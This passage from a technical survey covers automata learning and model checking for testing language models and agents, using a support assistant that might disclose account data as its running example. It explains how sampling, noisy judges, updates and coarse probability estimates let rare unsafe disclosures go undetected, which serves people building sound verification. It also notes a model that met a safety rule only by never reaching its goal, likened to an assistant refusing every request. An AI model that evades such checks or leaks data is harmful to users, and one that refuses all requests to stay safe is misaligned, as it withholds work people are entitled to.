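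Providers can remove this variation by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 replies rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the serving software SGLang. SGLang also lets users set a random seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at higher temperatures too.

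A fixed seed makes classical learning possible, but the learned model describes only the answers the assistant gives with that seed. If the assistant discloses data in response to a certain query one time in ten, about nine seeds in ten will not produce the disclosure. Testing at temperature zero has the same drawback if the deployed assistant runs at a higher temperature.

### Learning from frequencies

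A learner can include the randomness in the model instead of removing it. In a Markov decision process, each state has one output, and each input leads to possible next states with fixed probabilities. A stochastic Mealy machine attaches the outputs to the transitions instead, so it often needs fewer states. In the support assistant's table, a cell could then read "refuse with probability 0.9, data with probability 0.1".

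Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, adapted L\* to such systems. Each cell of their table holds a count of every output seen after a given history and continuation. Two histories lead to the same state if every continuation has the same output probabilities after both. The learner sees only frequencies, so it applies a statistical test. If an output occurred *f*₁ times in *n*₁ trials after one history and *f*₂ times in *n*₂ trials after the other, the histories count as different when

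|*f*₁/*n*₁ − *f*₂/*n*₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂).

A smaller α means that two histories' frequencies must differ by more before the test treats the histories as different. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 trials each, the frequencies must differ by more than 8.6 percentage points. Suppose the assistant disclosed data in 10%, 16% and 22% of trials after three histories. The test would match the first history with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. The learner therefore has to group histories by a rule of thumb, starting with the one it has observed most often.

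Tappler and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the learner finds the correct states after finitely many samples and its estimated probabilities approach the true ones. As with the earlier convergence theorems, the proof does not establish how many samples are enough.

Both kinds of model assume that the input and the observed output together determine the next state. This is doubtful for a language model, because a label such as "refuse" covers many texts, and the exact text stays in the context window. A refusal that mentions an exception for emergencies might make the next disclosure more likely than a plain refusal would. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) note in *Active model learning of stochastic reactive systems* that grouping inputs or outputs into classes is a common source of non-determinism.

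With a probabilistic model, the model checker calculates the highest probability of a forbidden output over all the ways a user might choose inputs. If each request by an unverified user has an independent 10% chance of success, a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting the data. The specification therefore needs a limit, such as "the chance of a disclosure within ten turns is below 1%".

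### What repetition costs

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of repetitions needed to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ:

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the number of repetitions per query is 738. Repeating each of the 18,000 queries for a machine with 30 states and 20 inputs would take 13.3 million conversations. At an illustrative one cent each, they would cost about $133,000. If each conversation lasted one second and they ran one after another, they would take 154 days, compared with five hours without repetition.

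The 95% confidence applies to each estimate separately, so up to 900 of the 18,000 estimates could be expected to miss by more than 0.05. To be 95% confident that all 18,000 are within 0.05, the tester would need 2,698 repetitions of each query, or 48.6 million conversations.

Adaptive sampling can avoid much of this work. If a query gets the same label 59 times in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that other labels make up less than 5% of the answers. If 95% of the queries get the same label every time, stopping after 59 repetitions for those and continuing to 738 for the others would take about 1.7 million conversations instead of 13.3 million.

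Muškardin and colleagues' learner concentrates on histories whose state is still unclear. A history that could match three known states gets four times the weight of one with a single match. The learner combines these histories in a tree, and the tester chooses each input at random according to the weights, then follows the branch that matches the system's output. This takes fewer attempts than waiting for one exact sequence of outputs. With two equally likely outputs at each step, a particular sequence of eight outputs would take 256 attempts on average.

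In one experiment, a robot moved around a grid with 35 states and four inputs, and sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Markov decision process, 2019 learner | 391,530 |
| Markov decision process, 2024 learner | 68,736 |
| Stochastic Mealy machine, 2024 learner | 44,954 |

In the largest saving that *Active Model Learning of Stochastic Reactive Systems* (Tappler, Muskardin and colleagues, 2021) reports for the earlier version of this work, the total fell by a factor of 8.7. Most of the saving came from better sampling and earlier stopping, and the rest from the change to Mealy machines. That change does not always help, and for a simulated slot machine it increased the number of runs from 456,243 to 622,285.

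The 2024 learner used 68,736 runs, about 14 times |*I*|*n*², the leading term for a deterministic system of this size. At the same ratio, a machine with 30 states and 20 inputs would take about 250,000 conversations and cost $2,500. This estimate is rough because the grid has far fewer than 20 inputs.

Choosing the runs also made the models more accurate. In the 2019 experiment, the learner found all 35 states and estimated the robot's best chance of reaching its goal within 11 steps at 97%, close to the true 96%. A passive learner with about the same amount of data found 21 states and estimated the chance at 23%.

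But a learned model can miss important outcomes. In a larger experiment on a coin-tossing protocol with 272 states, Tappler and colleagues' learner produced a 163-state model after 98,064 runs. The model gave one outcome a probability of zero, although its true maximum probability was about 11%. If that outcome had been a disclosure, the model checker would have reported that it could never happen.

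Probability estimates accurate to within 0.05 are also too coarse for rare failures, because they cannot distinguish an assistant that never discloses data from one that discloses it once in 1,000 attempts.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Repeating a query works when the correct label is also the most common one. Otherwise, more repetitions make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. For example, if a judge mislabels a reply 60% of the time, the majority of 101 labels is wrong about 98% of the time.

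*LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2024) replaces the teacher in Angluin's game with a probabilistic one that may answer a membership query wrongly. Asking again does not correct the error, but the teacher's counterexamples are always correct.

In their experiments, a language model receives a description of a simple automaton, such as one that accepts words with an even number of *a*s, and answers whether the automaton accepts a given word. In learning-based testing, the model's closest counterpart is the judge, not the system under test, and a tester has to measure the judge's errors separately.

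A classical learner cannot recover from a wrong label by itself, because a later counterexample will contradict the label. LearnAnyWay (Angluin and others, 1997) replaces a label when a counterexample shows it is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that this becomes impractical with long counterexamples, because analysing them requires more queries and so introduces more errors. Their method, LAPR, also uses a passive learner to find and correct suspicious labels. It learned every automaton in a set based on 28 textbook exercises, whereas LearnAnyWay learned 83%.

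### How CAPAL compares histories

*Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) introduces a learner called CAPAL that does not rely on any single label. To decide whether two histories lead to the same state, CAPAL uses a class query, which adds many different continuations to both histories and counts how often the labels disagree.

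Suppose 10% of labels are wrong. Two histories that lead to the same state will disagree on about 18% of continuations, because exactly one of the two labels is wrong with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9. CAPAL adds a margin for chance, which is at most about 14 percentage points for 100 continuations and α = 0.05. With the full margin, it treats histories as different if they disagree on more than 32% of continuations. If the correct labels for two states differ on half the continuations, the observed labels will also differ on about half, so CAPAL will usually separate the states.

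States that rarely differ are harder to separate. If the correct labels of two states differ on only 10% of continuations, their noisy labels will disagree about 24% of the time, and CAPAL will usually treat the states as the same. A hidden disclosure is likely to be a rare difference of this kind, so the learner needs a counterexample to find it.

Chen and colleagues prove that CAPAL finds the exact automaton with high probability if fewer than half the labels are wrong and every wrong hypothesis gets a correct counterexample. The number of equivalence queries grows in proportion to *n*, and the number of membership queries is of the order

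|*I*|*n*²ρ + *nm* + *c*|*I*|*n*ρ.

Here *m* is the length of the longest counterexample, *c* is the number of continuations per comparison, and ρ is the number of inputs needed to reach the most distant state. With 20 inputs, 30 states, ρ = 5, *c* = 100 and *m* = 30, this comes to about 391,000 queries.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption about counterexamples. CAPAL stops only when the teacher confirms that its hypothesis is correct, and a black-box tester has no such teacher. The proof also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires errors on different continuations to be independent. A judge that accepts every disclosure beginning with an apology makes the same error on many continuations, so comparing more of them may not reveal the error.

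The experiments used GPT-4o as the teacher and prompted it in several ways. The table shows the share of wrong labels and the share of automata that each learner got exactly right.

| How GPT-4o answered | Wrong labels | TTT | LearnAnyWay | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| With a second check of the reasoning | 4.4% | 46% | 71% | 68% |
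| With reasoning and similar solved examples | 4.7% | 57% | 71% | 82% |
| By writing a program that labels words | 1.3% | 75% | 79% | 93% |

CAPAL did best in four of the five cases, but better labels helped more than a better learner. Even TTT, which has no protection against wrong labels, did better with the program as the judge than CAPAL did with step-by-step reasoning. Where possible, a tester should therefore judge replies with a program, such as one that searches them for a planted account balance.

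The evidence is weaker than it appears because the table probably covers only the 28 textbook exercises, not the 200 automata the paper describes. All the success rates are multiples of 1/28, and the TTT results match those from 2024. The comparison also leaves out LAPR.

Chen and colleagues also tried a teacher that overlooked up to 10% of counterexamples at random. CAPAL usually still learned 80% to 95% of the automata, and nearly all of them when it made each equivalence query up to four times. Repeating a fixed conformance suite would not help in the same way, because a suite that lacks the sequence needed to reveal a fault will miss it every time.

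### What a reset requires

All these learners assume that every query starts from the same state, so if the assistant has memory or tools, the tester must restore everything an earlier query could have changed.

Suppose the support assistant saves a note that the user has verified their identity, and the note carries over to new conversations. The learner sends V, opens a new conversation and sends A, and the assistant returns the data. The learner records a disclosure to an unverified user, although the earlier V caused it. The assistant might have refused A if the learner had sent it before V, so the results depend on the order of the queries.

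The tester could delete the notes after each query or use a new account each time, which would take 18,000 accounts in the running example. For tools, the tester can restore a copy of the customer database or simulate the tools completely. Simulation is the only safe choice for actions a tester cannot undo, such as sending an email or paying a refund.

The tester can check whether the reset works by running the same queries in two different orders. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, something has probably carried over from one query to the next.

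### A model learned across an update

Deployed systems also change for reasons unrelated to the tester's queries. In Williams and colleagues' study of OpenAI deployments, the rates of some kinds of misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next. A provider may also change the system prompt, a filter or a tool while keeping the model's name. Even if all of these stay the same, running the model on different GPUs can alter its replies.

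A model learned partly before an update and partly after it may match neither version. Suppose the old support assistant has its original fault of disclosing data on AAA. An update fixes this fault but introduces another, in which R no longer cancels verification and VRA returns data.

The tester starts with the two-state hypothesis and runs the W-method suite with *k* = 1. The tests that begin with V come first, and the old version passes them all, including VRA. The provider then installs the update, and the new version passes the remaining tests, including AAA. The tester skips duplicates and so never runs VRA on the new version. Every answer matches a safe two-state model, although both versions are unsafe and either one would have failed the full suite.

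If the provider offers a fixed version, the tester should use it for the whole campaign and record its identifier. Otherwise, the tester can rerun a random sample of earlier queries at regular intervals. If the system's answers are repeatable and an update changes the labels on 3% of the earlier queries, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of revealing the change. A change that affects only one rare sequence would probably go unnoticed.

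Repetition makes this problem worse because a 154-day campaign is much more likely to include an update than a five-hour one. After an update, the tester can keep the old model as a first hypothesis but has to rerun the conformance tests on the new version.

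## Automata learned from neural networks

In most experiments on learning automata from neural networks, researchers avoid the problems with random answers, resets and updates. They run a network on their own computer with its weights fixed, restrict it to a short list of symbols, and read its labels or probabilities directly, so they need no judge. If learning fails even under these conditions, it is unlikely to work on a deployed assistant.

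### Recurrent networks with perfect test scores

In the 1990s, researchers divided a recurrent network's memory into regions and treated each region as a state. Omlin and Giles, for example, cut the range of every number in the memory into equal intervals. With 50 numbers and two intervals each, this gives 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used L\* instead in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). Their networks accept or reject any string of symbols, so a membership query is a single run of the network. To answer equivalence queries, the researchers build a second, cruder automaton from regions of the network's memory and walk through both automata in parallel.

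If the two automata disagree about a string, the network's classification of that string shows which one is wrong. If L\*'s automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample, and if the cruder automaton is wrong, a classifier splits one of its regions and the walk starts again. Every counterexample is therefore real, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

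This worked well on small languages. It recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard benchmarks with at most five states. In 36 of 54 further experiments with random automata of 5 or 10 states, it ended with exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one case it stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that fitted the network poorly.

A harder task was to recognise balanced parentheses in strings that also contain letters, with an alphabet of 28 symbols in total. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting, so L\* produced a series of automata, each handling one more level than the last. The researchers tested two common types of recurrent network, gave each extraction 400 seconds, and compared their own search for counterexamples with random sampling.

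| Network | Source of counterexamples | Nesting depth reached | Agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Search through the memory | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Search through the memory | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

Random strings rarely contain deep nesting. Six random symbols have a 1 in 482 million chance of being "((()))", although longer strings with letters in between can contain the same nesting. The search through the GRU network's memory found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Random sampling never found this mistake, and the network had labelled all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly.

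Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexamples in 400 seconds except the one the researchers had supplied.

A third network, which also had perfect scores, was trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed exactly the intended automaton, in which a model checker would have found no violation. It took another 85 seconds to discover that the network also accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. A tester who had stopped after a minute would have reported a faulty network as correct.

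When the extraction reached the 400-second limit, it was unfinished and the automaton for this network had 118 states. L\* separates two states only when the network gives different outputs for the same continuation from each, so the network has at least 118 states.

A company renting a language model cannot search the model's memory, so it can use only one of the two methods for finding counterexamples, the one that missed these errors.

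### The full loop on recurrent networks

Mayr and Yovine treated the network as a black box and used the PAC version of L\*, which answers equivalence queries by testing random strings. L\* may never finish if no finite automaton matches the network, so they limited the number of states and the query length.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues ran the whole learning-based testing loop in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). Their specification is an automaton that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept. In one example, a matching closing tag must eventually follow every opening tag in an XML document. A finite automaton cannot recognise valid XML in general, but it can check this weaker rule for a fixed list of tags.

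Random strings replace the full equivalence query and test only whether the network accepts anything that the hypothesis rejects. The hypothesis can safely accept strings that the network rejects. If the hypothesis accepts everything the network accepts, and the specification allows everything the hypothesis accepts, then the network accepts nothing that the specification forbids.

The loop found wrongly accepted strings faster than either random testing alone or extracting an automaton first and checking it afterwards. Later measurements by Pellen and colleagues on protocols and controllers agree with this. The path to a violation often ran through a cycle in the hypothesis, and the tester could then repeat the part of the string that followed the cycle to generate a family of likely failures.

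Khmelnitsky and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than it appears when random testing finds no violations. They prescribe ln(2/ε)/(2γ²) random strings to show that the violation rate is below ε with confidence 1 − γ. This swaps ε and γ, since Hoeffding's inequality, which their proof uses, gives ln(2/γ)/(2ε²).

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, the printed formula gives a sample size of 1,521 strings. A network that breaks the rule on just over one in 1,000 strings would pass that test about 22% of the time, when the test is supposed to limit this to 5%. The mistake does not affect the violations found, since those were confirmed on the networks themselves.

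### What no algorithm can decide

Marzouk (2020) describes the long-term goal of this research in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* as a compiler that would turn the program hidden in a network's weights into a symbolic one that ordinary model-checking tools can analyse. But Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no general procedure can check such a compiler's output.

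Their proof concerns recurrent language models and probabilistic deterministic finite automata (PDFAs). In a PDFA, each symbol leads from a state to one next state, and each state has a probability for every possible next symbol and for the end of the string. The language models in the proof have a single hidden layer and use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such model and every PDFA, whether each string has the same probability under both.

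If each model's string probabilities add up to 1, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the automaton give to the same string. It can list strings until the remaining ones have a total probability below the permitted error in both models. The two probabilities of any remaining string then differ by less than that error.

The computation may still take too long. Over a finite set of strings, approximating the largest difference is NP-hard. Deciding exact equivalence on such a set is EXP-hard for the single-layer networks, which rules out an efficient algorithm for all cases. These finite-set results are closer to the case of a model with a limited context window, because undecidability requires strings of unlimited length.

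### Small transformers

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) extended the method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers. A transformer has no memory that it updates symbol by symbol, so they partitioned the space of vectors it computes just before its output layer. They learned Moore machines, which attach outputs to states instead of transitions.

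For each of seven languages over the symbols 0 and 1, they trained three tiny transformers with one layer and 16 numbers per symbol. They used strings of 32 symbols for training and 100 for testing. For five of the languages, the extraction recovered the intended machine in all three runs, each time in less than a third of a second.

One of the other two languages was Parity, which contains the strings with an odd number of ones. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and by the end of the test strings they did no better than guessing. Yet in two of the three runs, the extracted machine was the correct two-state machine for Parity, evidently because the search had compared the machine and the transformer only on short strings.

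Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method returns the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language. The Parity runs show that it can also return the correct automaton when the transformer has not learned the language, since those transformers failed to track parity in longer strings.

In another experiment, extraction exposed a fault in transformers trained only on strings that belong to the target language. Such strings never visit a garbage state, which a string enters after an error and can never leave, and the transformers did not learn these states. For the language of strings made up only of ones, the extracted machine had no garbage state and predicted the transformer's outputs on every test string, but those outputs were wrong at all of the last ten positions.

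Sequence accuracy, a popular score, would not have revealed this. It counts a string as rejected at the first symbol the transformer marks as invalid and ignores the rest, so a transformer can score 100% without learning the garbage state. Similarly, an assistant that should permanently lock an account after a breach might fail to keep it locked if its training conversations never included a breach.

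### Learning probabilities instead of labels

A language model directly outputs a probability for each possible next token. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L\* to learn PDFAs from these probabilities. Each cell of its table holds the probability of a continuation's last symbol, given everything before it. The probability of a whole string would be less useful because it shrinks with length. A string of twenty symbols, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about one in a million, so all long strings would look alike.

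A recurrent network can give slightly different probabilities after almost every history. The learner therefore treats two histories as the same state if their probabilities differ by no more than a tolerance *t*. With *t* = 0.1, a probability of 0.30 matches 0.38, and 0.38 matches 0.46, but 0.30 does not match 0.46. Matching within a tolerance is therefore not transitive. The frequencies that Tappler and colleagues compared had the same problem.

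Weiss and colleagues handle this by clustering. The learner groups similar histories, then splits the clusters until all members of each cluster are within the tolerance of one another and each symbol leads from a cluster to only one next cluster. But the result depends on the initial clustering, so the same observations can produce different automata.

Quantisation removes this choice. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals. Two distributions match if every symbol's probability falls into the same interval in both. With κ = 10, 0.30 and 0.38 fall into the same interval, and 0.46 falls into the next. Matching is transitive, so every history belongs to exactly one class.

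Quantisation treats 0.399 and 0.401 as different because they fall on either side of a boundary, but it treats 0.301 and 0.399 as the same. Weiss and colleagues decided against quantisation because of this drawback.

A PDFA can also be a good approximation of a model with infinitely many states. Carrasco and colleagues give the example of a model that writes only the letter *a*. It writes another *a* with probability 0.4 or 0.6, depending on how many it has already written, in a pattern that never repeats. An automaton with a single state and a probability of 0.5 is always within 0.1 of the model's probability, but a learner that distinguishes 0.4 from 0.6 would keep finding new states forever.

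Coarse intervals can also hide rare failures. Suppose one symbol stands for disclosing data. With κ = 10, probabilities of 0 and 9% fall into the same interval, so the learner may merge a state in which the model never discloses with one in which it does so 9% of the time. Raising κ to 100 narrows the intervals, so such a merge can hide only disclosure rates up to about 1%.

### The TAYSIR competition

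The task in the 2023 TAYSIR competition was to replace trained recurrent networks and transformers with simpler models. One track consisted of language models. In *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, Baumgartner and Verwer (2024) later tested a learner derived from L# on ten of these language models. The learner queries only the probabilities of whole strings and computes the next-symbol probabilities from them.

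They compared their automata with those of the competition's winners, who had also used automata learning. The table shows four of the ten models. The error is the mean squared difference between the probabilities that the automaton and the network assign to a string.

| Model | Symbols | Winners' states | Winners' error | Baumgartner and Verwer's states | Their error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 866 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 21 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
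| 2 | 20 | 131 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 91 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 20 | 170 | 0 | 16 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10 | 33 | 1,412 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 38 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Across all ten models, Baumgartner and Verwer's automata had between 10 and 91 states, and the winners' had between 55 and 1,412. Baumgartner and Verwer take the low errors as a sign that a few states capture the language well. The low errors are weak evidence for a tester, because most strings have tiny probabilities anyway. With 33 symbols there are 35,937 strings of length three, so their average probability is below 0.00003.

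The learner accepts a hypothesis if none of the probabilities it assigns to 10,000 random strings is wrong by more than 0.0001. An automaton that gave every long string a probability of zero would usually pass this test. Walkinshaw's simulated SSH client presented the same problem.

### GPT-2 with a guiding automaton

*Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) applies PDFA learning to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far too many for a learner's alphabet, so the researchers coupled it to a guiding automaton that lists the symbols allowed at each step. All other symbols get a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the allowed ones are rescaled to add up to 1. The learned automaton describes GPT-2 only under this restriction.

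Because so many probabilities are zero, most histories can never occur. The researchers' learner, Omit-Zero, makes no queries about them. It also never merges a state in which a symbol is possible with one in which that symbol is impossible, however small the symbol's probability in the first state. On random automata with 1,000 states, it was about 24 times as fast as the standard learner.

In one experiment, GPT-2 generated numbers between 0 and 1 and was restricted to the ten digits. The researchers learned an automaton in at most 30 seconds, then compared 10,000 numbers drawn from it with 10,000 drawn from GPT-2. With the numbers sorted into ten bins, a χ² test gave a *p*-value of 0.64. If the two distributions were identical, chance would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time. Three other tests, including one of the numbers' lengths, also found no significant difference.

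They then allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens and gave the learner 300 seconds. With ten bins the match still looked good (*p* = 0.76), which means the automaton got the first digit right. With 20 bins, and on a test that compares the whole distributions, the *p*-values were extremely small, so the automaton was measurably wrong about the finer details. It was still far more accurate on the first digit than Outlines, a tool that restricts a language model's output directly. Even a very good match is no evidence about outputs too rare to appear in 10,000 samples.

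In another experiment, the researchers tested GPT-2 for gender bias. They gave it "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in", restricted the completions to ten fields, and kept only the two most likely. They did this under two settings of the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If the tokeniser puts a space before each word, "medicine" is a single token. If it doesn't, the word is split into "med", "ic" and "ine", and its probability is the product of the three tokens' probabilities.

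| Sentence | With the space | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

Engineering appears only for the man when the space is included and only for the woman when it is left out. Including the space is probably fairer, since GPT-2 normally encounters whole words after a space. But a tester who didn't know about the setting could draw either conclusion from the same model and ten fields. The tokeniser is part of the adapter, so a test report needs to state the tokeniser's settings along with the alphabet.

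### Unrolling a planner's probabilities

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) unroll the model's possible outputs for each input into a tree, instead of guessing a small automaton. The tree is a Markov chain whose states are the texts written so far. Each token with a probability of at least 0.5% gets its own branch. The method sets aside less likely tokens, paths whose total probability falls below one in 10,000, and outputs longer than 20 tokens.

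The model checker PRISM then calculates the exact total probability of the kept paths that end in, say, a valid plan. If that total is *p* and the paths set aside have total probability *u*, the true probability of a valid plan lies between *p* and *p* + *u*.

Their main system under test is a small GPT-2 that plans how to manufacture a part. It reads six features of the part, such as geometry and tolerance, and writes a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. Its vocabulary has only 53 tokens, and there are 7,840 possible parts. The researchers studied eight checkpoints, trained on 1% to 70% of the data.

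By convention, a plan starts with one operation that gives the part its shape, continues with operations that remove material and ends with finishing. The last column of the table shows the share of test parts for which the method guarantees a correctly ordered plan with at least 90% probability.

| Training data | Test accuracy | Probability of kept, complete plans | Probability set aside | Parts with the guarantee |
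|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 12.8% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 94.9% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 100% |

Test accuracy measures greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The checkpoint trained on 15% of the data got all 5,488 test parts right, but it placed 9.3% of its probability on completions that greedy decoding never selects. A factory that sampled its plans would get one of these completions about one time in eleven. The method does not show whether they are good alternatives or nonsense.

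From the 10% checkpoint onwards, no kept plan has its operations in the wrong order. At the 15% checkpoint, however, the average probability of a wrongly ordered plan could still be anywhere from 0 to 9.3%. Spieker and colleagues note that a non-zero result proves a violation exists, but a zero result does not rule one out.

Expanding more branches narrows the gap slowly. In a sample of 50 parts, five rounds of expansion reduced the median share set aside from 9.0% to 6.7% for the 15% checkpoint. For the 70% checkpoint, about 1.9% remained unreachable even when the researchers lowered the threshold for a branch to 0.01%.

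The method can also produce an example of the most likely failure. For one part, the 1% checkpoint could begin its plan with a finishing operation, 5-axis grinding. This plan has a probability of 0.35%, and greedy decoding never selects it.

The researchers also tried the method on a model that writes molecules as text, which has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The average Markov chain had 13,150 states, compared with about 16 for a well-trained planner, and extracting one took eight minutes. For 110 of 200 prompts, none of the paths the method kept ended in a chemically valid molecule, although some of the discarded paths may have.

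Unlike a learned Mealy machine, such a tree never treats two histories as the same state, so it supports no conclusion about longer outputs or other inputs. The planner's results are informative about all possible parts only because there are few enough to list. A chat assistant accepts far more inputs than anyone could list, and its replies often run to hundreds of tokens. A company that sees only text also lacks the token probabilities the method uses.

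### Agents without memory

The state problem disappears if the model has no memory. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, let language models act in simulated environments. Each prompt describes only the current situation, and the model replies with an action. The researchers also fix the random seed, so the same situation always leads to the same action.

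One tool queries the model once in every situation the model can reach and combines the answers with the known rules of the environment. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability of a failure. This requires no equivalence query because the environment already defines the states.

The tests covered five small open models in three environments, and the resulting Markov chains had 4 to 691 states. In one environment, an agent crosses a frozen lake on a grid of 16 cells, and only a third of its moves go in the intended direction. Four of the five models fell into the water with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

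The fifth model, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it could reach only four cells and so could not get to the goal, which is six moves from the start. It satisfied the safety requirement by staying within those cells, much as an assistant that refuses every request would never disclose data. A specification for an assistant should therefore also include what the assistant must do.

A result can depend on the adapter here too. In a taxi simulation, the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, never ran out of fuel. However, two of its replies contained no valid action. The tool is designed to substitute a default action in such cases, so the result applies to the model and the substitution rule together.

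Written reasoning makes even small checks slow. DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours to cover the 17 states of the frozen lake, and it exceeded the five-hour limit in a stock-trading simulation. Llama 3.2 covered the same lake in 13 seconds. (Current models would probably play these games much better, but each query would still take time.)

A developer could make an assistant memoryless by replacing the conversation with a short summary before every reply. For the support assistant, the summary might record only whether the user has verified and whether there have been 0, 1 or 2 refusals. That gives six situations, and the assistant could no longer react to anything the summary leaves out. The user's latest message would still be free text, so the tester would need an alphabet for it.

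Most chat assistants instead read the whole conversation before each reply. None of these studies ran the full learning-based testing loop on a large deployed chat assistant. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran the full loop, but on recurrent networks that only accept or reject strings.

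## Models learned from recorded agent runs

Language-model agents carry out tasks through a series of tool calls, and the companies that run them usually keep logs of what the agents did. A passive learner can build an automaton from these logs without querying the agent. The logs are easy to collect and come from real tasks, but the learner cannot query the agent about behavior that the logs omit.

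### What positive examples leave open

Most passive learners start with a prefix tree, in which every recorded run is a path from the root. They then merge nodes on the assumption that they represent the same state. A merge usually makes the automaton accept runs that nobody recorded, so the learner needs a way to detect incorrect merges. The classic algorithm RPNI uses negative examples, which are sequences the system cannot produce, and rejects any merge that would make the automaton accept one.

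Logs contain only positive examples, the sequences that did occur. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every regular language from positive examples alone, however many it receives. (A regular language is any set of sequences that a finite automaton can recognise.)

Suppose an agent does nothing but search, and the learner has to work out whether there is a limit on how many searches it may make in a row and, if so, what the limit is. If there is no limit, a successful learner must at some point conclude this from a finite log, say one in which the longest run has 50 searches. But an agent with a limit of 50 could have produced the same log. The learner would then be wrong, and no later run could correct it, because every run of up to 50 searches is also consistent with there being no limit.

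Exact learning is possible with negative examples. *Improving Model Inference in Industry by Combining Active and Passive Learning*, by Yang, Aslam and colleagues, explains that RPNI needs positive examples that visit every state and transition, and negative examples that distinguish every pair of states. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) calls a sufficient set of this kind a characteristic sample, but a tester cannot tell from a log whether it contains one.

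The log of a deterministic system includes some negative information, because an assistant that refused a request cannot answer it after the same inputs. The log of an agent that picks its actions at random includes none, since the agent may call a different tool the next time.

Without negative examples, learners rely on rules of thumb. According to Yang and colleagues, the resulting models can allow behaviour the system does not have and omit behaviour it does. Rare behaviour is especially likely to be missing. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* (2022) reports that passive learning from random inputs needed far more data than active learning to cover the same behaviour.

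### A merge rule that fixes the number of states

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, learned automata from twelve public datasets of agent runs on tasks including coding, web browsing and customer service. They first converted each message into an activity, such as "search", "edit" or the name of a tool. Each dataset has between 6 and 42 activities.

Their method then merges all histories that end in the same activity. In the run "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state, so the automaton contains a loop between searching and editing. Finally, the method drops any transition that occurred only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

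The automata have between 7 and 43 states. In every dataset, they could follow an average of at least 99.7% of the steps in runs held back for testing. Cho and colleagues conclude that agents can be described compactly despite their apparent complexity.

However, small automata are no evidence that the agents have few states, because the merge rule fixes the number in advance. There is one state for each activity and one for the start, so 6 activities give 7 states and 42 give 43, however complicated the agent is. Other learners found very different numbers of states in the same 2,000 runs of a coding agent:

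| Learner | Merges two histories if | States | Steps replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
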